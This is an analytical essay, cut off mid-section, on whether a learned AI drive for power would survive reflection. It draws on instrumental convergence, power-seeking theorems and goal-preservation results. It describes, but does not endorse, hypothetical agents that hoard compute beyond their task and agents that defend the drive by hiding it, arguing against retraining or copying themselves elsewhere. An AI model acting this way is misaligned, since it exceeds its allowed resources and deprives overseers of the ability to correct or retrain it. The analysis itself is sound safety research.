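# Why a learned drive for power may survive an agent's reflection on its own values

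## The claim and how a means becomes an end

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Developers train such systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a scoring process rates the attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. Training may also give an agent values, meaning stable tendencies to steer towards some outcomes and away from others, even if nobody chose them. One such value might be a desire for power and resources that persists when they are no longer useful. Arguably, an agent able to examine and revise its own values would be less likely to give up this desire than most other values it had picked up by accident.

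In an invented example, an agent runs machine-learning experiments for a company. It trained on thousands of tasks. On many of them, jobs crashed, estimates ran short, or a second attempt became necessary, so the agent finished more often and scored higher when it reserved more computing capacity, or compute, than its plan called for. Now the company asks it to rename a folder of files. The job takes two seconds and extra processors cannot speed it up, but the agent reserves them anyway. The example expands on a story by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who publishes under the name TurnTrout, in which an agent tends to reserve extra compute for experiments "just in case". Turner also labels his story as made up.

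From the outside, this could be an error of judgement. One test would be to convince the agent that the extra capacity will never help with this task or any later one. An agent that had merely overestimated its needs would then release the processors, while one that wanted compute for its own sake would keep them, and would give up a little of something else it wanted to do so.

### Terminal, instrumental and convergent values

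A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it values only because it helps to achieve something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful, not because they love making it. It adds that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. Philosophers disagree about which things deserve to be ends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contrasts the hedonist, for whom happiness may be the terminal goal, with the deontologist, for whom the highest good may be acting in accordance with a moral law. That dispute can stay open here, because the question is what the compute agent wants for its own sake, not what it ought to want.

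Terminalization is the process by which an instrumental value becomes a terminal one. It is only one source of accidental values, which are terminal values that training produces but the designers did not intend. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists several hypotheses about the goals a future AI system might acquire. For example, the system might pursue a distorted version of its written instructions, or it might aim to score well in training. It might also pursue things that merely correlated with high scores. Kokotajlo counts knowledge, power and resources as a special case of this last hypothesis because they are useful in so many settings.

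*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of that last idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five of these convergent values: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (the tendency of an agent to prevent changes to its final goals), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Even an agent with the goal of calculating the digits of pi would have reason to seek all five. The thesis allows for exceptions. An agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or whose rivals already hold them, may gain too little to justify the effort.

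The five do not include power by name. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), formalises it as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, which an agent can gain through resources or through control over others. Power in this sense is useful for most goals more or less by definition. The definition leaves open whether a particular thing, such as a block of idle processors, gives an agent any power in its situation.

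A drive for power is a terminal value placed on having power. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for convergent means because it suggests a psychological tug that may not exist. People have good reason to file their tax returns, for example, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it. The word fits the compute agent better because the agent keeps reserving processors after the reason for doing so is gone.

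### Mill on money and power

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described how terminalization happens in people long before AI existed. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he argued that people ultimately desire nothing except happiness. An obvious objection is that people also desire things like virtue, money, power and fame. Mill replied that these start out as means to happiness and then become parts of it.

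Money is Mill's clearest case. Coins have no more original appeal than a heap of shiny stones, and their worth lies only in what they buy. Yet the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and it can keep growing while the desires for the things it would buy fade. If people wanted money purely as a means, its appeal would fade with those desires. Mill thought power and fame differ a little because each seems to bring some immediate pleasure, but he attributed their strongest attraction to "the immense aid they give to the attainment of our other wishes".

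Mill's proposed mechanism is association. Power helps people satisfy one wish after another, so they come to connect it with all of them and eventually want it for itself, in some cases more than anything else. Mill adds that the means may become a more important part of the end than any of the things it was a means to. If he is right, a means is more likely to become an end the more wishes it helps satisfy, which makes convergent values the obvious candidates. But he was writing about human minds, based on observing himself and others, and whether training a neural network does anything similar is a separate question.

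Mill also describes habit, which resembles terminalization but is different. People keep doing many things from habit that they first did for a reason, sometimes without noticing and sometimes against their considered preference. In Mill's terms, will can become detached from desire. The compute agent might likewise reserve processors only because it always does so at the start of a job, without wanting them. If the usual way of reserving processors became unavailable, an agent that wanted compute would look for another way to get it, whereas an agent with only the habit would carry on with the renaming.

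A means can also be mistaken for an end in the reward that designers give an agent, before the agent has any values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, and common methods of learning a reward function from human choices fail to separate the two. A toy example with three states then shows how much damage a small confusion can do. The agent receives a reward of 0 in a waiting state, −1 for each visit to a stepping stone, and a large amount, M, for reaching a goal. After each visit to the goal, it must wait a long time before it can try again.

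Suppose M is 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps, so going round the circuit earns about 0.1 per step. If the designers mistakenly credit the stepping stone with a twentieth of M, an agent that stays there collects 5 per step by the mistaken measure, and staying becomes the best policy. By the true measure it loses 1 per step, the worst possible result in that world. Marklund and colleagues prove the general result only for this example, and it concerns the reward function, not what a trained agent comes to value. It does suggest a second way an accidental value could arise, since training on such a reward directly rewards the agent for the means.

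### Turner's argument from reinforcement

The argument in Turner's 2024 essay, *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, doesn't depend on a mistake in the reward. The first of its six premises is that people will set up AI systems to work autonomously and reliably. This is a safe forecast about developers, since Kokotajlo describes agents from late 2024 that already took in screenshots and issued mouse clicks and key presses. The second premise is that this process will reinforce and generalise behaviour that completes tasks reliably. Reinforcing such behaviour is the purpose of reinforcement learning. That the behaviour will generalise to new situations is an empirical expectation, which may hold for some behaviour and fail for other behaviour.

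The next two premises are that many tasks involve power-seeking and that the AI will complete them by seeking power. "Power-seeking" must be read broadly here, to include acquiring money, access or spare processors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide and seek among movable objects, and the hiders learned to use the objects as tools, building shelters as a means of staying hidden. The *Overview* says it is reasonable to expect more intelligent agents to learn to use power and resources as means too, but the experiment did not show this.

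If the agent does complete tasks by seeking power, the fifth premise, that training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking actions, needs little further support. Developers could try to prevent this by penalising those actions. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that because power-seeking often leads to useful outcomes, which earn reward, the penalties could end up favouring power-seeking that is discreet or poorly monitored.

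The earlier premises concern behaviour. Only the sixth concerns motives, and the argument depends on it. It is the conjecture that the circuits training has strengthened will likely prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit. Turner calls these circuits "subshards", after shard theory, which describes a trained mind as a set of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. The podcast AXRP (2023) contrasts that picture with ruthless, coherent optimisation. A comment under *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* paraphrases a reply in which Turner explained that the desire for power belongs to the agent as a whole, not to the individual circuits.

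Turner states the sixth premise more confidently in one version of his argument than in the other. On his website, the circuits "likely" prioritise power for the AI itself. In the shorter version that he posted as TurnTrout on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, there is "a decent chance" that they do, and the conclusion is weaker to match. Turner supports the premise by arguing that reward depends on an agent's actions and not its motives. An agent that wants power for itself and an agent that wants it briefly, to finish the assigned task, both take the power-seeking action, so reinforcing the action might strengthen either motive. This shows that the sixth premise could be true, but not that it is likely. Kokotajlo objects that the goals developers intended would also have led to high scores in training, so the agent may have learned those instead.

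Turner's argument led him to two predictions, which he called vague, about systems built within three years. He expected agents to be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and to seek power outside the situations they trained on, in ways that do not seem to belong to any larger plan. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that ordinary instrumental power-seeking would look the same. Seeking power for its own sake and seeking it as a means can indeed lead to the same behaviour. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the same supplement as the page on terminal goals, says that an AI might want to grow larger or smarter as a terminal preference, but that it would seek to improve itself anyway as a means to everything else it wanted.

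### The claim in four premises

Suppose that training has produced a drive for power, by whatever route, and that the agent then examines its own values and decides which to keep, change or drop. Whether the drive survives this reflection is a question only for an agent with more than one terminal value. If power were the only thing the agent valued, it would have no other value by which to judge the drive. Discussions of convergence, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes, tend to picture an agent whose single overriding goal determines all its instrumental ones. But an agent with several values can judge one of them by the others, here called the remaining values.

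1. Power serves nearly every other goal.
2. A drive for power therefore rarely conflicts with the agent's remaining values.
3. Reflection removes values mainly because they conflict with others.
4. A drive for power also helps to protect itself.

Conclusion: reflection is less likely to remove a drive for power than to remove other accidental values.

Premise 1 is Bostrom's thesis applied to power. Premise 2 moves from the usefulness of having power to the harmlessness of wanting it for its own sake, and the word "therefore" marks that step. Premise 3 is about reflection in general and would apply equally to a taste for music. It includes the word "mainly" because conflict is only one of the reasons Bostrom mentions for revising final goals. People sometimes want to make their goals more consistent, but an agent might also drop a value that will hardly ever matter to save the resources needed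 to store it.

Premise 4 goes beyond goal-content integrity as Bostrom describes it. An agent has some reason to protect any of its final goals, because it will do more for a goal in the future if it still has that goal. A drive for power is special because satisfying it also gives the agent the means to protect the drive. An agent that has gathered compute, money and influence for their own sake is better placed to resist changes to itself.

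The conclusion compares the drive for power with other values an agent learns by accident, such as sycophancy. Turner applies the same six steps to sycophancy. People train AI systems to produce answers they approve of, echoing their beliefs earns approval, and training may leave the system inclined to echo them. If the compute agent has this inclination and also cares about giving correct answers, the two conflict whenever a user is wrong. Its liking for spare processors seldom gets in the way of a correct answer and sometimes helps it find one. The claim is therefore that reflection is more likely to remove the sycophancy than the drive for power, though it might remove both.

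### Tolerated, kept or defended

One way a drive may survive reflection is for the agent to tolerate it. The compute agent might discover that it likes spare capacity, work out that this takes a few minutes of processing a month from its other projects, and leave the liking alone because removing it would be more trouble than that. To predict this outcome, one has to show that keeping the drive would set back the agent's remaining values less than removing it would. The drive need not do any good, but the agent must have noticed it, since a drive that escapes examination has survived by oversight. Mill took a similar view of the acquired desires for money, power and fame, which the utilitarian standard "tolerates and approves" until they do more harm than good. But Mill measured harm by the general happiness, whereas the reflecting agent consults only its own remaining values, which may include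 no concern for anyone else.

An agent actively keeps the drive when it judges that its other values do better with the drive than without it. Such an agent would restore its liking for compute if an accident deleted it. This takes a stronger argument, because an agent without the liking could still reserve extra processors whenever a task called for them. One must therefore show that wanting compute for its own sake adds some benefit beyond the usefulness of compute itself.

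An agent defends its drive for power when it resists someone else's proposal to change that drive. For example, if the company's engineers plan to retrain the agent, it might hide the drive, argue against the plan or copy itself to another machine. This requires the agent to foresee the retraining, have some way to affect it, and think resistance is worth the risk of discovery. The agent does not need to approve of the drive, because the drive itself can motivate resistance if losing it would mean gathering less power in the future. An agent could also judge the drive useful and still let the engineers remove it, if it cared more about accepting their corrections.

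Premises 1 to 3 imply at most that the agent would tolerate the drive, since a value that causes no conflict may also do no good. Premise 4 is relevant to whether the agent would defend the drive. None of the four implies that the agent would actively keep it.

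## How an agent decides whether to drop one of its values

Suppose the compute agent reads through its own logs, notices that it reserved processors to rename a folder, and works out that it likes having them. It now has to decide whether to go on liking them. Call the value under examination A and the remaining values R. Here A is the liking for spare compute, and R is everything else the agent values for its own sake, such as finishing jobs and giving correct answers. The agent could decide in four steps:

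1. Predict what it would do from now on if it kept A.
2. Predict what it would do from now on if it dropped A.
3. Evaluate both futures.
4. Drop A if the future without it is better by enough to justify the trouble of changing, and otherwise keep it.

If the agent dropped the liking, it would still reserve extra processors for jobs that needed them, but not for folders. So the futures with and without the liking differ only where it changes what the agent does.

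The agent needs a standard for evaluating the futures, and it has at least two options. It can judge them by everything it values now, including A, or it can set A aside and consider only how R would fare. A smoker, for example, might have a pill that would permanently end her craving. She might count the enjoyment of future cigarettes as a reason not to take it. Or she might decide to leave that enjoyment out, because the craving is what she is evaluating, and consider only her health and savings. Even if she predicted both futures perfectly, the two standards could lead her to opposite decisions.

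### The cost of keeping a value

The following model is a simplification devised for this report, not a result from the literature. A policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might meet. V_R(policy) is how well the agent expects R to fare under a policy, and V_A(policy) is the same for A. Both are weighted by how much the agent cares about R and A, so their sum is the policy's overall score. An ideal agent always finds and follows the policy that scores highest by the values it has, so it follows the policy that is best for R and A together if it keeps A, and the policy that is best for R alone if it drops A.

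By the all-values standard, an ideal agent never gains by dropping A. The policy it follows with A has the highest combined score of any policy, so the policy it would follow without A can at best tie. This holds even if acting on A takes time away from the agent's other values. Suppose the agent likes having compute, and reserving it takes an hour a day from useful work. The agent already weighed that hour when it chose its policy. If it had valued the hour more than the compute, it would have stopped reserving the compute while still liking it.

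The same reasoning protects any terminal value. If the agent's inclination to echo its users' mistaken beliefs is also terminal, that inclination survives as surely as the liking for compute. So if agents reflect this way, a drive for power is no more likely to survive than sycophancy. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument become irrelevant, because conflict with its other values never leads an agent to drop a value.

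Those premises matter only if the agent leaves A out of the standard, or at least gives it less weight there than it has in everyday decisions. Take the simple case, in which the agent judges by R alone. By this remaining-values standard, the cost of keeping A is

C(A) = V_R(policy without A) − V_R(policy with A)

and the agent drops A when C(A) exceeds the cost and risk of the change. Retraining takes effort, for instance, and might damage something in R by mistake.

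For an ideal agent whose values nobody else reacts to, C(A) is never negative. The policy without A is by definition the best one for R, so the policy with A cannot beat it. The cost is zero if the same policy is best both for R and for R and A together. R can therefore give an ideal agent reason to tolerate A, when the cost is too small to bother about, but never reason to keep A actively. (For a bounded agent the cost can be negative, which changes this.)

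C(A) also has an upper limit. An ideal agent that keeps A will sacrifice some of R only if A gains at least as much in return, which means that

C(A) ≤ V_A(policy with A) − V_A(policy without A).

If the compute agent would give up at most a minute of useful work to have an idle processor, it loses at most a minute of work per processor by having that preference. A value that carries little weight cannot make an agent give up much of what else it wants. A strong drive for power could, depending on how often the agent has to choose between power and something else it wants.

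Small losses from keeping A can add up, because they continue for as long as the agent keeps it, while the loss from making the change occurs only once. If A sets R back by c every month, and the agent values each month at a fraction γ of the month before, the total loss is c/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is a hundred times the monthly loss. A patient agent with a long future might therefore get rid of a liking that takes up only a few minutes of processing a month.

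The results for both standards assume that the agent's values matter only through its actions. This assumption would fail if the company deleted any agent it found to have a liking for compute. An agent that expects this could drop the liking even by the all-values standard, since a deleted agent gathers no compute. The assumption would also fail if the agent's remaining values included an objection to being greedy, however little the greed affects its conduct. The agent would then have a reason to drop A that the comparison of policies leaves out.

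### Which agents preserve their goals

The usual argument for goal-content integrity relies on the all-values standard. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states this argument using a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. If the agent cares only about maximising that score and can predict that an action would alter the function, it will never take that action.

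In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned an early version of this argument, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, into theorems and looked for agents to which it does not apply. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will use at the next step. Each step gives it a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The agent can make any change to itself at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it makes the main result more general, because an agent that keeps its goals when it can freely change them should also keep them when it has fewer opportunities to change them.

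The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command instead of a move, and one such command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent enters that command depends on how it evaluates the future.

An agent that Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It enters the command that changes its utility function, because afterwards every position on the board gets the maximum score, even a lost one. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if changes to itself could not affect its later choices. It is indifferent between actions that have the same effect on the game but different effects on its own code, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic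 agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how a change would affect its later play. It leaves the function alone, because a player that gives every position the maximum score will win fewer games.

By the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. In the proof, an agent that has chosen well so far considers a new policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, the new policy has a lower expected score than the old one, so the agent does not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Hibbard had earlier shown only that one of the optimal policies does not modify itself. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks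 ties at random. The guarantee applies only to situations that actually arise, so a realistic agent might acquire a policy that would choose badly in circumstances it never meets.

A realistic agent judges by the all-values standard, since its utility function covers everything it wants. But the theorem protects only the agent's choices, not its list of values. If the agent would make all the same choices without A, it can delete A. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a drive for power that never affects a decision, though such a drive does no damage either.

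Everitt and colleagues also make the assumptions that the model of A and R needed. Their utility functions ignore self-modification as such, which excludes the agent that objects to its own greed. The environment does not respond to the agent's modifications, and nobody else can change the agent, which excludes the company that deletes agents for what they want. The theorem also does not imply that the original utility function was a good one. If the designers made a mistake and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, which Everitt and colleagues list as a problem with such agents. Another problem they mention bears directly on reflection. Designers might want an agent's utility function to keep changing as it learns more about what they want, but a realistic agent would rather turn itself into one that no longer learns.

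It is an open question whether a trained system would be realistic in this sense. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic design with reinforcement learning, where the agent tries to optimise whatever utility it receives at each step. A hedonistic agent would have little reason to keep a drive for power, or most of its other values, because it would prefer to want something easier to get, and power is among the hardest things to get enough of. It might still seek power after dropping the drive, because in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

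An agent's attitude to any one of its values is harder to predict when it has several. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but whether it serves the whole set depends on what the other goals are and how much each one weighs. Similarly, keeping A is good for A but may not be good for A and R together. If an ideal agent's values affect only its conduct, keeping A at least does no harm by the standard of A and R together. For other agents, the answer depends on the details.

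Weaker claims about goal preservation may therefore be safer. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality recommends to an agent with randomly selected desires, and finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. This supports Bostrom's conjecture, but other considerations can outweigh a bias. *The Veto Variable* (2026) grants a similar point about instrumental convergence in general, that showing an agent has an incentive, without showing how strong it is, isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

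### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that uses its current goals to judge the future. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Since the instrumental convergence thesis is about means, its supporters have to show that an agent that abandons a goal has failed to be means-rational.

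Southan and colleagues argue that an agent breaks no rule of instrumental rationality by abandoning a goal. While it has the goal, it can take all the necessary means to it. After it abandons the goal, those means no longer lead to anything it wants, so it is not at fault for neglecting them. It can therefore abandon the goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has. Southan and colleagues do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

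In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She paints all day without pressing it. The next morning she has no interest in the wall and leaves it half finished. By their reasoning, she was never instrumentally irrational, because she painted on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

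The obvious reply is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button even though she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would not get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues discuss this as the "delay objection". They answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal as long as it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens, because it then never fails at a goal it has at the time. But the complaint against Marian is that she wanted something, knew what it required of her, and didn't do it. The wall staying half white is not the problem, since people often fail at their projects without being irrational.

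The philosopher John Broome's version of the rule, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* discusses, supports this complaint. Suppose a person intends an end, and believes that it will not come about without a certain means and that the means will not come about unless she intends it now. According to Broome, rationality requires her to intend the means now. On the first day, Marian intends the blue wall and has both of these beliefs about pressing the button. She breaks the rule while she still has the goal, and nothing that happens on the second day can change that.

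She could also have avoided breaking Broome's rule by giving up her intention to paint the wall when she decided against the button. The rule forbids only intending an end without intending the means, so she can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end. Southan and colleagues therefore seem right about an agent that drops a goal outright, but wrong about one that still holds the goal while letting it lapse.

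An agent can have a reason to keep a goal even if no rule of rationality forbids dropping it. When it deliberates, it has to compare its options somehow. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips today, but one would also make the agent want cakes from tomorrow on. If the agent looks only at today's paperclips, it is indifferent. If it counts the paperclips it expects over its whole existence, as a realistic agent would, it chooses the action that leaves its goal alone, because an agent that wants cakes will not make many paperclips. Southan and colleagues can reply that instrumental rationality doesn't oblige an agent to evaluate the future in that way, and they may be right. What a particular AI system would do then depends on how training has shaped its evaluations, which a theory of rationality cannot settle.

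Whether an agent drops a value also depends on what exactly it wants. Ronya, a character from the same debate, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she refuses a slice. If on Monday she wanted to eat every slice she was offered, even after losing her taste for cake, then she could have foreseen that giving up the goal would lead her to fail at it. But if she wanted to eat cake only for as long as she had a taste for it, then losing the taste is not a failure by her own standards. Many appetites are conditional in this way, but a parent wants her children to be safe even if she someday stops caring.

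A drive for power could be of either kind. The compute agent might want to have spare processors next year even if it no longer wants them by then. If so, dropping the drive counts as a loss by the all-values standard. But if it wants to have them next year only if it will still like having them, the all-values standard gives it no reason to keep the drive.

The comparison between a drive for power and other accidental values doesn't depend much on who wins this debate. If instrumental rationality permits an agent to abandon its goals, the agent may abandon either sycophancy or a drive for power. And an agent that drops A because C(A) is high is taking a means to R, which is instrumentally rational on anyone's account.

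### Cheesecakes and curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predict that AI systems will use their current preferences to decide on their future ones. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the book's online supplement, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When the AI reflects on this preference, it sees that having it leads to enormous cheesecakes, which it wants, so it finds nothing to fix. It would want to fix a habit of overconfident predictions about biology experiments, because accurate predictions make almost any goal easier to achieve. A human observer would see both the overconfidence and the desire for cheesecakes as defects, but the AI would see only the overconfidence as one.

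People reflect similarly. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for the spread of genes, but people who learn this do not conclude that they should spend all their time donating sperm or eggs. Most would rather love a few children, and they judge the goal of spreading genes by that preference rather than the reverse.

An AI might, by contrast, drop its curiosity. The same page describes curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating how much a piece of information is worth. An AI could have an impulse to explore without being fond of it. Once the AI could do the calculation explicitly, it might decide that it no longer needed the impulse and remove it. Humans value curiosity for its own sake, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this was inevitable.

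When the cheesecake AI reflects on its values, its strange preference is part of the standard it uses to judge them. The curious AI's curiosity affects what it does every day but isn't part of its standard, so it judges the impulse only by whether its other goals still need it. A tendency can therefore have a strong effect on an agent's behaviour and no weight in its decision about which values to keep.

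Training might have given the compute agent either sort of liking. It might care about spare processors as the cheesecake AI cares about cheesecakes, and defend them as one of the things that make its future worth having. Or it might feel a pull towards reserving processors that it would calmly delete on reflection. We could not find out which by convincing the agent that extra capacity will never be useful, since in both cases it might keep reserving processors until it reflected on its values. The claim that a drive for power rarely conflicts with other values helps to explain the drive's survival only if the liking is more like curiosity, because an agent that cared about processors as the cheesecake AI cares about cheesecakes would keep the drive even if it conflicted with all its other values.

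Luck may partly determine which of these an agent ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a specific thought they had on a specific day, at around age six, and who doubt that the same thought would have had the same effect later. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such small accidents to have large effects on an AI that is starting to modify itself. The AI may eventually reach what philosophers call a reflective equilibrium, in which its core preferences hardly change. But agents that begin with nearly the same values could reach very different equilibria.

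### When values merge

So far, A and R have stayed fixed while the agent compared them. In his essay *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a less orderly process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism. People who become utilitarians start out with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions but not all. Ngo thinks an agent has to trade off simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarians accept some unwelcome conclusions because they care much more about simplicity.

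An agent can lose a value in this process without deciding that keeping it means giving up too much. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake and then becomes a utilitarian. This person concludes that honesty is good only insofar as it is useful, and starts lying whenever lying is more useful. Honesty has turned from an end into a means, which is the reverse of terminalization.

Reflection could also create a drive for power. Ngo expects that early in training an AI may come to value things that tend to earn reward, such as satisfying its curiosity, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources. It might later systematize these into "gaining power over the world". The drive would then not exist before reflection, so asking whether it survives reflection would miss how it arose. But an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might instead systematize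 them into benevolence towards other agents, and would then value power only as a means.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources in general, and its developers train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward there as valuing resources. If it is also the simpler value, the AI might lose the broader one. Or an agent might fold all but one of its values into a single overarching value. The remaining value would then account for a large share of the complexity left in the agent's values, so the agent might drop it to simplify them.

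One commenter under the essay asks why an agent would replace its values with a simpler one. If it values X, Y and Z, and someone points out that a simpler value W would generate all three, it still values X, Y and Z. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. This objection applies the all-values standard again, and it looks right for an ideal agent.

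Ngo replies that the old values were never precise enough to serve as a standard. Before someone systematizes her moral rules, there may be no fact about what to do when two of them clash, or about what counts as a lie in a borderline case. He expects highly capable minds to have ways to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. The commenter answers that people with conflicting rules do eventually decide, which suggests that they were weighing the rules against each other all along. Ngo says this doesn't describe people who live by moral rules, because they refuse to treat morality as maximising anything. If he is right about AI systems as well, V_A, V_R and C(A) may have no exact values until the agent has done some systematizing.

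The same commenter suggests a simpler way an agent might drop a value. A psychopath loves money and power, and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He never does it, because the loss of money and power always outweighs the thrill. He might as well train himself out of the urge, to save the effort of considering it. Deleting it would change none of his choices, so even a realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues could do the same. An agent that prefers simplicity might likewise delete a drive for power if the drive always agreed with its remaining values, so complete agreement could count against the drive.

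Ngo calls his account very speculative, and he suspects that AI systems will systematize their values much less than people do. People mostly systematize their moral values, and rarely feel any need to do the same with their taste in food. He also expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than humans, because artificial neural networks are less constrained in size and data than brains, so there is less need to simplify. If he is right, many of the values such a system picked up in training would remain separate, and it could still examine them one at a time.

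## Why a drive for power may cost the other values little

Suppose the compute agent examines its liking for spare processors in isolation and judges it by R. The verdict then depends on C(A), how much worse the agent does by R if it keeps the liking. Premises 1 and 2 imply that C(A) is small for a drive for power. If power serves nearly every other goal, an agent that wants power for its own sake will mostly act as it would have on its remaining values alone. To check this, we need to know what power is, whether agents with many different goals would pursue it, and when wanting it leads an agent away from its other goals.

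### Power as average attainable value

The best-known formal definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent is in one state, takes an action, and moves to another state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The power an agent has in a state is

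POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)].

The agent's current state is s, and r is a reward function, so r(s) is the reward for being in s. (Turner and colleagues write R for the reward function, but R already stands for the remaining values here.) A reward is multiplied by the discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows the best policy for r. E is an average over possible reward functions, weighted by their probability. POWER therefore measures how well the agent could do from its current state if someone picked its goal at random.

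The formula subtracts r(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in state s, whereas power concerns what it can still affect. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without this fraction, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in, its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With three such states, it is 3/4. Each additional state raises POWER by less than the one before.

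The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give odd results. Some policy would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. For limited agents, they suggest using the best policy the agent knows about instead.

### What the theorem proves

A robot at a fork might have to choose between two rooms. It cannot come back once it has chosen, or enter either room by another route. Everything it could do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which also offers something extra. According to the theorem, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left.

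"At least as many" refers to a count of the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, going right is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as going left. If an assignment makes going left strictly better, we can swap the reward of each state in the left room with that of its counterpart in the right room. Going right is then strictly better, because the right room now offers everything that made the left room attractive. Every assignment that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two of them share a partner.

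A related theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future, and therefore only about where they can end up. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Most reward functions make some other state a better place to end up, so most make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions one could define on the game's states don't resemble its real score, but most still give the player a reason not to run straight into a ghost.

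The theorems assume a finite world and an agent that can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues say that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They also acknowledge that the theorems count every reassignment equally, even though designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The theorems are only about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

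Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one small environment, going north gives the agent a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3. But if all rewards are equally likely, going north-east is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. Going north still lets the agent reach every place where it could settle after going north-east, but for most goals it is a detour.

This example bears on premise 2, that a drive for power *rarely* conflicts with the remaining values. An agent with a strong enough drive for POWER would go north, which is the wrong way for two thirds of the possible goals. But it could still reach the same destination after a short delay. So a drive for power can conflict with the agent's other values often and set them back only a little, though a single conflict could also set them back a great deal. C(A) depends on the total loss, and the number of conflicts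 is only a rough guide to that.

### Having power and pursuing it

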